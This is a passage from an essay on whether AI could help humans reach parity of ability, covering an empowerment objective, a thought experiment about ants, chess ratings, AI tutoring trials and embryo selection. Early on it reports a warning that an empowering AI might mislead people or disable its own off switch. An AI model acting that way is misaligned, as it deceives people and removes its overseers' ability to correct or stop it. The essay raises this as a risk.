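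Heitzig and Potham say it is only their intuition that such an AI would teach people useful skills. They also warn that the gap between humans and AI could widen, because an AI doing research on people's behalf might make discoveries that only it could understand and use. It might sometimes mislead people about one another, or disable its own off switch if it thought people needed its help. To reduce dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could make the AI assume a small chance that it will one day start acting at random or even working against human power. Teaching would then be more valuable, since people would keep the skills they had learned if the AI failed.

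*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops the same framework and again bases its objective on each person's capability to attain goals. That capability can come from a reliable helper or from the person's own skill, so the objective favours growth most when help is likely to end.

### Humans who serve ants

All these aims depend in some way on what people can understand or want. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer explores this limit by imagining that ants had somehow made humans serve them. In one of his short fictional memoirs, the humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters. They do nothing beyond these immediate tasks, so they never develop medicine, and disease destroys the colonies. In another, the humans understand the disease but may take only actions an ant could recognize, so they turn infected ants away from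 the nest but may not develop a drug.

Another group is allowed to do almost anything except alter what the ants hold sacred, above all the ant hill. It has covered Mars with laboratories to defend the ants, who remain on Earth exactly as they were and don't know what a planet is. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to spread to other planets, even if this meant living in slightly different hills. An AI that protected human life as people now conceive it could likewise keep people safe but leave them undeveloped.

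Conitzer's last memoir resembles the first reading of CEV. In it, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood spaceships and modern physics. He doubts that the question has a meaningful answer, because ants that understood such things would no longer be the same kind of creature. The council might give up and maximize the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would follow the council's idea of what is good for ants more than the ants' own.

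Conitzer assumes throughout that nobody enhances the ants or, by analogy, the humans, and he does not present his story as an argument for uplift. Without that assumption, the story suggests a practical reason for uplift. If the ants could learn enough to understand spaceships, they could say whether they wanted any, and the council would have less to guess. Similarly, an AI that wanted to follow human wishes would get better instructions from people who understood more of their options. But the enhanced ants might want things that would have appalled the original ants, and an AI that trusted its own guesses would see little need to ask.

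### What AI companies say they want

Companies already publish the aims they intend for current AI systems. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, describes the character it wants its AI model Claude to have. It counts honesty, encouraging genuine connection and "supporting a person's growth" as signs of real care. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives and to avoid encouraging reliance that they would not endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but Claude should treat the request differently if she has said that she wants to improve.

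This is close to the condition that a carer can be faulted for withholding help only if the dependent wants to grow. Asking what she would endorse on reflection is also an extrapolation in Yudkowsky's sense, though usually a short one. But the example concerns ordinary programming skill, which Claude could help her develop without bringing her close to its own level. Anthropic also gives high priority to humans' ability to oversee and correct AI during the current period of development, which protects people's power to check the system whether or not they become more capable. Anthropic admits that Claude may not always behave as the document describes, so the document is better evidence of what Anthropic intends than of what Claude will do.

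Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude and underplayed its effects on people. He contrasts it with OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company describes as mainly for human readers. The audience matters here because people can hold a company to a promise about their growth only if they can find and understand the promise.

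### Permission or requirement

All of these aims permit an AI to help adults grow, but none requires it to help them reach parity. To require that, designers would have to make growth an explicit aim. They might tell the AI to help people understand and do more with their own minds if they want to, even when doing the task for them would be easier. Without that last condition, the AI could keep doing tasks for people who wanted to learn to do them themselves.

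Yudkowsky leaves such instructions out mainly because designers may be wrong and their mistakes may be hard to remove later. An AI with a fixed order to uplift humanity might keep pressing people who had thought carefully and decided to stay as they were. Restricting the order to people who want help removes much of this danger, though the designers would still have to define what counts as wanting it.

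This matters for the uplift test because an AI could follow CEV and never offer to help people grow, if their extrapolated wishes did not include growth. So could an AI that faithfully obeyed people, if nobody asked for that help. In either case, the missing offer would result from the aim the AI's designers chose. It would not show that the AI had escaped their control or was keeping humans for its own purposes.

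## What counts as parity, and whether humans could reach it

Designers who told an AI to help humans grow toward parity would need a way to measure progress. Equal standing is fairly easy to measure by reading a constitution and counting votes, but equal ability is much harder because a person might match the AI at one task and fall far short at another. The AI might also keep improving while she tried to catch up.

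### Chess as a measure of ability

Chess players have an agreed scale for comparing one mind with another, which is rare. The Elo system, named after its inventor Arpad Elo, gives every player a number based on past results. Counting a win as 1 point and a draw as ½, the weaker player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where D is the difference between the two ratings. Equal players expect half a point each. With a gap of 800 points, the weaker player expects 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

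ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen as the top-rated human in December 2026, with 2804 points. Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind, so the formula gives each of them an expected score of about 48 per cent against him. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, has an estimated rating of about 3650, which is 846 points above Carlsen's. His expected score against it would be about 0.76 per cent, so in 200 games he could hope for roughly three draws and no wins.

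The calculation is approximate because the two ratings come from separate groups of players. Elo numbers describe results within a group, and the best humans and engines seldom play each other. Pohl (2026), who runs a rating list for engines, says that realistic human Elo numbers for engines no longer exist, and calls his own unit "Celo" to avoid confusion. Even among engines, the number depends on the list. The tester Graham Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in one chess variant and 3829 in another. A gap of that size between two players on one list would mean that the stronger scored 82 per cent.

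But an error of this kind would not change the conclusion. If the true gap between Carlsen and Stockfish were 200 points smaller, his expected score would still be only 2.4 per cent, and if it were 200 points larger, 0.24 per cent. By this measure, the best human is far from parity with a program that runs on a phone.

### The same gap on different scales

The ratio of two Elo ratings doesn't measure how much better one player is than the other, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Stockfish's 3650 is 1.3 times Carlsen's 2804, but adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink that ratio without changing any of the predicted results.

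The odds give a more meaningful ratio. The formula implies that Stockfish would score about 130 points for every point Carlsen scored, so in that sense it is 130 times as strong. On this scale, strength doubles with every 120 rating points, and Carlsen is about seven doublings behind. But there are other ways to measure chess strength. Someone who cared about the quality of individual moves might find that Carlsen usually chose the same move as Stockfish, and conclude that they were close.

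Some tasks also have a best possible performance. An adult who has learned noughts and crosses properly will never lose to a superintelligence, however intelligent it becomes. Programmers have calculated the correct result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and a person who has mastered one of the simplest endings plays it as well as any machine could. In 2019, Stockfish lost the final of a computer tournament after misplaying a seven-piece position that was a draw with correct play.

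Humans already have parity of ability in any task where they can reach the best possible performance. Nobody knows how much of running a civilization consists of such tasks. Dividing a cake fairly might be one, but designing an expedition to another star system almost certainly isn't.

### A model of the moving target

A simple model makes the moving-target problem easier to see. Suppose human ability doubles every *h* years and the AI's every *a* years. "Ability" has no agreed unit outside a few activities such as chess, and even there the choice of scale is partly a matter of taste. The model therefore shows only how the parts of the problem are related, and its results are not forecasts.

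If the AI starts S times as able as humans, then after *t* years the ratio between them is

S × 2^(t/a − t/h)

When *a* is smaller than *h*, this ratio grows without limit. If the AI doubles every year and humans every five years, the ratio grows 16-fold every five years. When *a* and *h* are equal, the ratio stays the same. Humans catch up only if they double faster than the AI.

The result is very different if the AI eventually stops at a ceiling, K times the human starting level. Humans then arrive after

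h × log₂(K) years

With K at 1,000 and *h* at 5, this is about 50 years. The AI's own speed does not appear in the formula, so it makes no difference whether the AI took a century or an afternoon to reach the ceiling. The height of the ceiling also matters less than one might expect, as these waiting times show:

| The AI's ceiling, as a multiple of the human starting level | Humans double every 5 years | Humans double every 25 years |
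|---|---|---|
| 130 (the chess gap) | 35 years | 176 years |
| 1,000 | 50 years | 249 years |
| 1,000,000 | 100 years | 498 years |

Raising the ceiling a thousandfold only doubles the wait, from 50 years to 100. The rate of human growth matters far more. The calculation also assumes that people can keep doubling their abilities until they reach the ceiling. If an ordinary brain can manage only two or three doublings, people will need a different kind of brain to get there.

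### How fast chess engines have improved

Chess also has a long record of measured progress. Since 2013, volunteers have lent their computers to Fishtest, a system for improving Stockfish. A version with a proposed change plays up to tens of thousands of games against an older version, and programmers keep the change if the results are statistically convincing. In Fishtest's first twelve months, Stockfish gained 120 rating points, almost exactly one doubling on the odds scale. By November 2026, the system had played more than 10.3 billion games. A person would need about 35,000 lifetimes to play that many, at ten games a day for 80 years each.

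A new method can also overtake years of gradual improvement. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaZero by having it play chess against itself, and within four hours it matched the chess program Stockfish 8. After nine hours of training, it won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points. The match was not entirely even, because AlphaZero ran on Google's specialized chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors. The result still illustrates a weakness of the model, which treats growth as smooth when it may come in jumps.

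Over a longer period the pace looks slower. The best engine on a Swedish rating list in 2008 had 3238 points, and Stockfish's 3650 in 2026 is only 412 higher, a gain of about 23 points a year, or one doubling every five years. The two figures come from different lists, but even if that understated the gain by 500 points, the average would be about 50 points a year, less than half of what Stockfish gained in its first year with Fishtest.

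This is some evidence against the idea that machine progress always accelerates, and it fits Thorstad's doubts about the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion. But the measure may understate progress. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two nearly perfect engines will draw almost every game and receive almost the same rating, even if one evaluates positions much better. Banks also explains that his group adjusts its time limits to match one older processor, which makes the comparison between programs fair but leaves out whatever engines gain from faster computers.

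Chess is an even weaker guide to general-purpose AI. Programmers have worked on chess for decades, and the best engines may be close to the limit of the game, while general-purpose systems may have far more room to grow. People also design most of the improvements to Stockfish, so its record cannot show what would happen if an AI did that work on itself. Tests of general-purpose systems have a ceiling too. Once a system answers nearly every question correctly, the test can no longer measure its growth, so a doubling time for a particular test is not a doubling time for intelligence.

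Human progress at chess is hard to measure for a different reason, which is that ratings only compare players with each other. If every player improved by the same amount, nobody's rating would move. So Carlsen's 2804, his lowest rating since November 2010, does not show that people have stopped improving.

Suppose people could grow only by raising children more capable than themselves, with each generation taking about 25 years. An AI that doubled in ability every five years would become 32 times as able in that time, so each human generation would have to be 32 times as able as the last just to keep pace. If the AI doubled every year, the figure would be more than 33 million. No school or breeding program could plausibly achieve either, so to catch up with an improving AI, humans would need methods that work within a lifetime.

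### Ways to close the gap

Humans might still catch up if physical limits stopped the AI from improving. Matter is limited and signals between stars are slow, so growth beyond some size might bring very little. The AI's improvement could also level off earlier, if each redesign added only half as much as the one before.

But a physical limit helps humans catch up only if they face the same limit as the AI. People with only a small fraction of the available matter, as in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, would have a lower limit. If the AI can reach 1,000 times the human starting level and humans have resources to reach only 10 times, they stop after about three doublings and remain at a hundredth of the AI's level forever. An AI that wanted them to reach parity of ability would have to share its matter as well as its knowledge.

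The AI could also choose to stop growing, or to grow more slowly than humans do. Suppose it is 1,000 times as able as humans, and its ability doubles every ten years while theirs doubles every five. Humans would catch up after about 100 years, twice as long as if the AI had stopped growing.

An AI that held itself back might take longer to cure diseases or prevent disasters. Its restraint might also fail if someone else built an AI that didn't hold back. A commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* raised a related objection to Yudkowsky's plan for a superintelligence without consciousness, warning that his high standards might let people with lower standards build a superintelligence first. An AI that held itself back would have the same problem unless it could also hold back its rivals, which would require it to remain stronger than they are.

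Another possibility is to improve humans by the same means as the AI, so that every advance in one benefits the other. This is often the hope behind brain emulation, since a mind in a computer could run on better hardware as it became available. In the model, however, this only makes the two rates equal. A human who begins a thousand times behind stays that far behind unless the AI also gives her a large part of what it already has.

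Nakamura's chess match against Stockfish in August 2014 is a small example of a person borrowing a machine's ability. Nakamura, then rated 2798, played two games with help from an older version of another engine, Rybka, and then two without help but with the white pieces and an extra pawn. Stockfish played without its library of openings or its tables of solved endings, and still won each pair by 1½ to ½. Four games are far too few to show how much Rybka helped. But Nakamura was relying on an older program against a newer one, and people would probably be in the same position if they enhanced themselves with technology their AI had already surpassed. Rybka's advice would also count as cognitive uplift only if Nakamura still understood more after the engine was switched off.

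Humans could also try to grow before building a superintelligence. Another commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* proposed first raising the wisdom of humanity as a whole. He thought this would probably take generations, but expected it to be easier than making an AI safe. The only reasons he saw to build the AI first were a catastrophe likely to come very soon, a wish to live to see the result, or personal enthusiasm for the idea.

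Someone replied that people have tried for at least 4,000 years to make human beings reliably good without finding a repeatable method, whereas they could copy a safe AI once they had built one. The reply is persuasive about moral character but less so about knowledge, which schools pass on fairly reliably. Coordination is the greater difficulty, because any country unwilling to wait for generations could end the head start for everyone.

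People might instead settle for being able to follow and check the AI's decisions. A chess player can often confirm that a combination wins once someone shows it to her, even though she would never have found it. Checking requires much less growth than equal ability does, but it may get harder over time. If the AI's plans become more complicated as it improves, an auditor who can follow them this year may be unable to in ten years, unless the AI keeps its explanations simple enough for her to understand.

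### The first person to catch up

Even if humans could reach parity of ability, they would probably reach it at different times. When growth compounds, small differences in its rate become large differences in ability. If one woman doubles her ability every four years and her neighbour doubles his every five, after a century she is 32 times as able as he is. This strengthens the objection, made to Yudkowsky's essay, that the fastest grower would overshadow everyone else.

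A ceiling would make the advantage temporary. If both neighbours stopped at 1,000 times their starting level, she would reach it after 40 years and he after 50. But ten years might be long enough for her to take control of things he could never get back.

Yudkowsky suggested that a single superintelligence able to set the rules for everyone could either separate the people who grew too fast from the rest or slow down their experience of time. If the woman's mind ran at four-fifths of normal speed, she would still double her ability every four years as she experienced them, but five years would pass in the outside world, so she and her neighbour would stay level. Yudkowsky thought this would free people from having to grow faster than they liked to keep up. Slowing people down could work only for minds whose speed someone can adjust, such as emulations, not for people with ordinary brains.

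Several commenters were unconvinced. One argued that everyone would want time to run as fast as possible for themselves, because a person who skips a thousand years has lost a thousand years of being human. The commenter conceded that the person might have those years later, which weakens the objection if lives are long enough. Another expected a race to the bottom in which people altered their own natures to gain an advantage under the rules. This commenter also thought society would split into groups living at different speeds, and that those who started ahead would form a permanent upper caste.

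Raising everyone to a shared standard that keeps going up would avoid a caste system. The critic rejected this too, because nobody could stand out except by luck or earlier fame. He preferred to create many new minds that cared little about status, so that the original humans could feel exceptional among them. That might make people happier, but it wouldn't bring them closer to parity, because feeling exceptional gives nobody a share in decisions. A shared standard is a much smaller sacrifice for people who want to help direct civilization than for people who want to be admired.

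All of these rules need an enforcer stronger than the fastest-growing person. A superintelligence could enforce them as long as it stayed ahead of everyone. Once somebody matched it in ability, it could no longer be sure of restraining her, so it would have to keep some power she lacked or hand enforcement to institutions strong enough to restrain them both.

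## Growth by teaching

Teaching is the least drastic way to help people catch up with an AI, because it leaves the brain as it is and a person can stop at any time. Researchers can also test it with existing AI systems. Since 2023 they have run randomized trials in schools and universities, and in several of these, students learned skills from an AI that they could still use without it. But an AI can raise students' scores while they use it and leave them knowing less than if they had never had it.

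### Answers and hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two AI tutors in a large Turkish high school. In the autumn of 2023, nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes, while the others used one of two chat programs, GPT Base or GPT Tutor, both of which ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

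*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, prints the instructions for both programs. The researchers told GPT Base to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions, so it usually gave the solution to anyone who asked. They gave GPT Tutor the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes. They also told it to ask what the student had tried, to start with as little information as possible, and never to give the full solution.

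These are the average scores out of 100. For the two AI groups, they are the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of the program:

| How students practised | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its students did no better in the exam than those with textbooks.

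GPT Base got the practice problems right only about half the time, but Bastani and colleagues found little sign that its mistakes misled students. When its reasoning was wrong on a practice problem, students did worse on that problem but not detectably worse on the matching exam problem. Its arithmetic mistakes, which students should have been able to catch, hurt their practice scores about as much as its reasoning mistakes, so students apparently copied its answers without working through them, even though practice counted towards their grades. A newer model would make fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but copying its answers would teach students no more. The trial cannot fully separate the benefit of hints from the benefit of accurate help, because GPT Tutor provided both.

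Students also misjudged how much they had learned. Those who used GPT Base did not realise they had learned less than the textbook group, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done much better than that group in the exam. If people can be this wrong about a single lesson, their feeling that an AI has made them wiser would be poor evidence that it has.

Many people, left to themselves, use AI in the way that teaches them less. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of science and engineering students in which 54 per cent used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 per cent used it as a shortcut to answers. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined records from ALEKS, a commercial learning platform, and concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they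 learned from them. Such records are weaker evidence than a randomized trial, and four of the researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS.

An AI tutor may also start well and get worse as the conversation continues. *SafeTutors* (2026) tested eleven language models as tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry. By its criteria, their teaching did harm in 17.7 per cent of single replies on average, but 77.8 per cent of longer conversations. Ten of the eleven were fairly small models that anyone can download, so the leading systems may do better.

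### Gains that remain without the AI

*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with GPT-4 in a Harvard physics course. The study compared AI tutoring with a class in which students worked on problems with an instructor's guidance, which usually teaches more than a lecture. The 194 students took two lessons, on surface tension and fluid flow, one in class and the other at home with the AI. The median test score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the AI lesson, so the gain with the AI was more than twice as large. Students spent a median of 49 minutes with the AI and about an hour in class.

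After adjusting for students' earlier results and other differences, Kestin and colleagues estimated that the AI lessons had an advantage of 0.63 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average student taught by the AI would do better than about 74 in 100 students taught in class. But students took the test straight after the lesson, so it shows little about how much they would remember later. The comparison also used 142 scores from AI lessons and 174 from classes, although every student was supposed to take both. If less diligent students were more likely to skip the AI lesson, the true advantage is smaller. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), the published version, reports in its abstract only that students learned "significantly more".

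Kestin's team gave the tutor step-by-step solutions and made it take students through each problem one part at a time. According to the American public broadcaster KQED, they also instructed it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. GPT Tutor had similar safeguards in Turkey but produced no gain in the exam. The Harvard students were learning the material for the first time, whereas the Turkish students were revising a topic their teacher had just reviewed, so an AI may have had less to add.

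*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial of a six-week after-school English programme in Nigeria. Students of about 15 attended up to twelve 90-minute sessions, working in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which also ran on GPT-4. Teachers supervised them and supplied opening prompts that made Copilot act as a tutor. On a pencil-and-paper test, students who had won places by lottery scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who had not, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to ahead of about 59 in 100. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year.

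The students without places had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from up to 18 hours of additional study. Only 64 per cent of the students with places and 50 per cent of the others took the final test, though De Simone and colleagues still found a benefit after allowing for the missing results. They also predicted gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year, but this assumes that later sessions would help as much as the early ones, which a six-week trial cannot establish.

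In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi (2025) tested whether help with one topic carried over to the next. Their trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. When a student got the first question on a mathematics topic wrong, Eedi's website provided a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. Students who chatted with LearnLM got the first question on the next topic right 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 60.7 per cent after a human tutor and 56.2 per cent after a hint. The advantage over human tutors is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

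Human tutors checked every message from LearnLM before a student saw it, so the result reflects their work too. They most often intervened to change the pace, because students lost patience when LearnLM kept asking them to explain answers they already had. Making people work for an answer is useful only while they are willing to do it. Three of the five tutors the researchers interviewed also said that supervising LearnLM had improved their own teaching. One of them began asking students how they had reached an answer instead of trying to identify the mistake herself.

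Few trials test people again after a delay, but Contractor and Reyes (2026) did so in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. Undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, and some, chosen at random, could use AI. Those with AI did better in an unaided test straight afterwards and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gains lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who let it write for them. If the students chose how to use it, the more interested ones may have preferred tutoring, which would exaggerate this difference.

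### Learning from a stronger player

In all these trials the AI taught things that human teachers already knew. A superintelligence would also know things that no human had discovered, and people might be unable to learn them. Board games provide some evidence about whether they could, because game-playing programs have already gone beyond human knowledge.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted new chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing itself. AlphaZero's knowledge is spread across the numbers in a neural network, so nobody can read it as advice. The researchers looked for patterns in those numbers that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from the ones it rejected. They kept the patterns that were unusual in human games and that another program could learn from examples. They then found chess positions that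 illustrated each idea.

Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four improved. Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack but that is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". However, they had selected ideas that another learner could pick up, so the experiment does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. With only four players, it is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from practice with that kind of puzzle.

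*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) studied a much larger group of experts. It analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional players of the board game Go made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, it used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning with the chance after the program's own choice. Human decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before, and these became associated with better decisions.

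This is good evidence that human experts had not reached their limit, even after centuries of study. But the players were not in an experiment, so other changes in training could have contributed. A professional could also improve on this measure by memorizing a program's usual opening moves without understanding them.

Better play has not made people equal to the machines, either. Chess professionals have trained with engines stronger than themselves for about two decades, yet even Magnus Carlsen is still far weaker than Stockfish.

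### The limits of an ordinary brain

The most optimistic figure for tutoring comes from a 1984 study by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, which De Simone and colleagues cite. He found that students with a personal tutor outperformed classmates by two standard deviations. None of the AI trials measured an effect that large. Even if an AI achieved that for everyone, an average student would do about as well as the top 2 or 3 in 100 do now. A society of such people might govern itself far better, but today's best students are nowhere near equal to a superintelligence.

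A more intelligent teacher might not raise this limit much. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines results from many studies, found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT, although the newer version was better at reasoning. The paper suggests that the lessons rarely needed the extra ability. A superintelligence might find much better explanations than any existing tutor, but the student would still have to understand and remember them.

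People can hold only a few unfamiliar things in mind at once. Experts partly get around this limit by grouping things, as when a chess master sees a king and the pawns in front of it as one familiar shape. Grouping works best when a problem divides into parts that a person can think about separately. If a plan has 100 parts and each affects all the others, there are 4,950 pairs to consider, and no textbook can enable someone to hold them all in mind at once. Teaching can also add to the mental effort. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined four studies of simulated surgery with 268 participants. It found, with low certainty, slightly better skills after AI tutoring than after expert teaching. The AI groups also reported more mental effort caused by how the material was presented.

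Reading speed and lifespan also limit how much people can be taught. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.6 billion words in 60 years. A language model trained on ten trillion words would have processed nearly 4,000 times as much. People don't need to read everything, and they can divide subjects among themselves. Explanations also improve. Calculus was original research in the seventeenth century, and teenagers now learn it at school. But every child has to start from the beginning, and if an AI keeps making discoveries, the amount to learn will grow faster than the time to learn it. Teaching alone is therefore very unlikely to produce the repeated doublings needed for equal ability.

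### Enough to consent and to check

Education might still be enough for people to follow and check an AI's decisions. A patient can give informed consent to an operation she could never perform if she understands what the surgeon proposes, the main risks, the alternatives, and what will probably happen if she refuses. By the same standard, people could consent to an expedition to another star without being able to design the ships. They would need enough science to ask good questions and enough time to consider the answers.

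The UK trial is a small example of people overseeing an AI that may have taught better than they did. LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors approved about three quarters of them unchanged. When they later reviewed their corrections, they found only five factual errors and nothing harmful. The tutors could oversee LearnLM because they knew school mathematics thoroughly, even if it sometimes wrote better questions.

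The Turkish trial suggests that people may not catch an AI's mistakes even when they know enough to do so. The students knew arithmetic but still handed in answers with arithmetic mistakes. Unlike the tutors, they had no particular duty to check the AI's work, and copying it was easier. People who have lived for decades under a reliable AI would have even less reason to check it, since they would almost never find anything wrong.

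Education is also more useful for some decisions than for others. A trained person can check each step of an AI's mathematical proof, however the AI found it. But if the AI recommends dismantling a planet because of a forecast about the next thousand years, she may understand the recommendation but have no independent way to test the forecast. She also can't easily tell which facts the AI has left out. The comparison with medicine is weaker here, because a patient can get a second opinion from another surgeon and look up how earlier patients did.

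### Testing people without the AI

To find out whether an AI was helping people grow, an observer should measure what they can do without it. The test should come months or years after the teaching and use new problems, so that people can't pass by remembering answers. The observer should also compare them with people who spent the same amount of time learning another way. Even the careful Turkish and Nigerian studies fall short of this standard, because the Turkish exam took place in the same session as the practice and the comparison group in the Nigerian trial received no extra lessons.

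To test people's oversight of the AI, the observer could secretly insert errors into its plans and count how many people notice. This would measure both whether they check the plans and whether they know enough to do so. The test would need repeating, because people lose skills they don't use. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration, worried about overreliance on autopilot, recommended that pilots use it less so that they could still fly safely if it failed.

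Learning is harder to test when the AI is teaching something that no human knew before. In the AlphaZero experiment, the correct answers were AlphaZero's own moves, so a grandmaster could score higher just by learning to agree with it. A better test would be whether grandmasters who had studied its ideas then won more games against equally strong players who had not.

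## Growth by changing the living brain

If an ordinary brain limits what people can learn, an AI that wanted them to match its ability would have to help them change their brains. People might choose or edit their children's genes, treat adult brains, or connect brains to machines. Companies already sell the mildest of these methods, embryo selection. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports that the American company Nucleus Genomics offers predictions about an embryo's future height, eye color and intelligence.

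### The arithmetic of embryo selection

In IVF, doctors fertilize several eggs in a laboratory and transfer one of the resulting embryos to the womb. A clinic can first read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants. Parents who want a more intelligent child choose the embryo with the highest score. Compared with picking an embryo at random, their average gain in IQ points is

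m × 15 × √(r²/2)

Here m is how many standard deviations the best of several random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, about 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, and r² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains among people in general. The formula halves r² because only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs among children of the same parents. The rest is between families, so parents cannot select on it.

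Suppose that a couple has ten embryos and the score explains 10 per cent of the variation. The scores then have a spread of 15 × √0.05, or 3.35 points, and the expected gain is 1.54 × 3.35, or about 5 points. Other cases work the same way:

| Embryos | Score explains 5% | 10% | 19% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
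| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 18.8 |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much, and few couples have many to choose from. Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026) reports that many get only two or three viable embryos per treatment cycle. Some embryos also fail to implant, and *Embryo Editing* notes that the parents must then settle for one that may score much lower.

The 50 per cent column reproduces the 11.5-point gain that *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) calculated for the best of ten embryos. The paper assumed a spread of 7.5 points among siblings, which would require a score far better than any that exists. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that common single-letter differences in DNA explain at least a third of the variation in IQ scores. A score built only from these differences would limit the gain from ten embryos to about 9 points.

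### The dispute over accuracy

A 2019 study in the journal *Cell* estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 3 IQ points. In September 2026 Nucleus advertised 14 points, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), but this is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The best embryo gains about 7 points over an average one, which would put an average child ahead of 68 people in 100.

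Nucleus says that its score accounts for about 19 per cent of the variation in ability between siblings. With that figure, the formula gives the results the company reports for five and ten embryos, so the company's arithmetic is sound if the 19 per cent is right.

That figure is possible, although *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* seems to rule it out. The paper takes 14 per cent as the most that any score of this kind could explain and calculates a maximum gain of about 6 points from ten embryos. It adds that one person's results on two IQ tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. But the paper's 14 per cent and Nucleus's 19 per cent measure different things. Nucleus tested its score against a short reasoning test, then adjusted for the test's unreliability, since genes affect a person's ability and not their luck on the day. When people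 retake that test, their two results have a correlation of only about 0.6. Without the adjustment, 19 per cent becomes roughly 11 per cent, which is below the paper's limit. The claim still rests on the company's own analysis.

The advertising industry's watchdog in the United States recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately determine which embryo will be the smartest, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The company's own figures support the objection. If a score explains 19 per cent of the variation between siblings, the sibling with the higher score will be more able about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. Parents can therefore gain a few points on average and still often choose the wrong embryo. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that doctors should not yet use such screening.

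Scores can also mislead by picking up social advantages that run in families with certain genes. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that companies can check for this by testing whether a score still predicts differences between siblings. Nucleus did so with about 40,000 siblings, but all of them had European ancestry. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* warns that such scores work poorly for people of other ancestries. An AI that relied on them would help some populations much more than others.

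### Many generations, or many rounds in a laboratory

If each generation gained another 5 points, raising the average by 45 points would take nine generations, or about 225 years, which is far too slow to keep up with an AI that keeps improving. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, and larger effects over several generations.

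The gains might not add up so neatly. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* describes a puzzling result from the UK Biobank, a large British health database. Genetic variants that seemed to directly raise ability in children who carried them tended to be associated with lower ability in children whose parents carried them. The correlation between the two effects was −0.59. If this is real, some of the gain might disappear in the next generation, though hidden flaws in the data are more likely, according to the essay.

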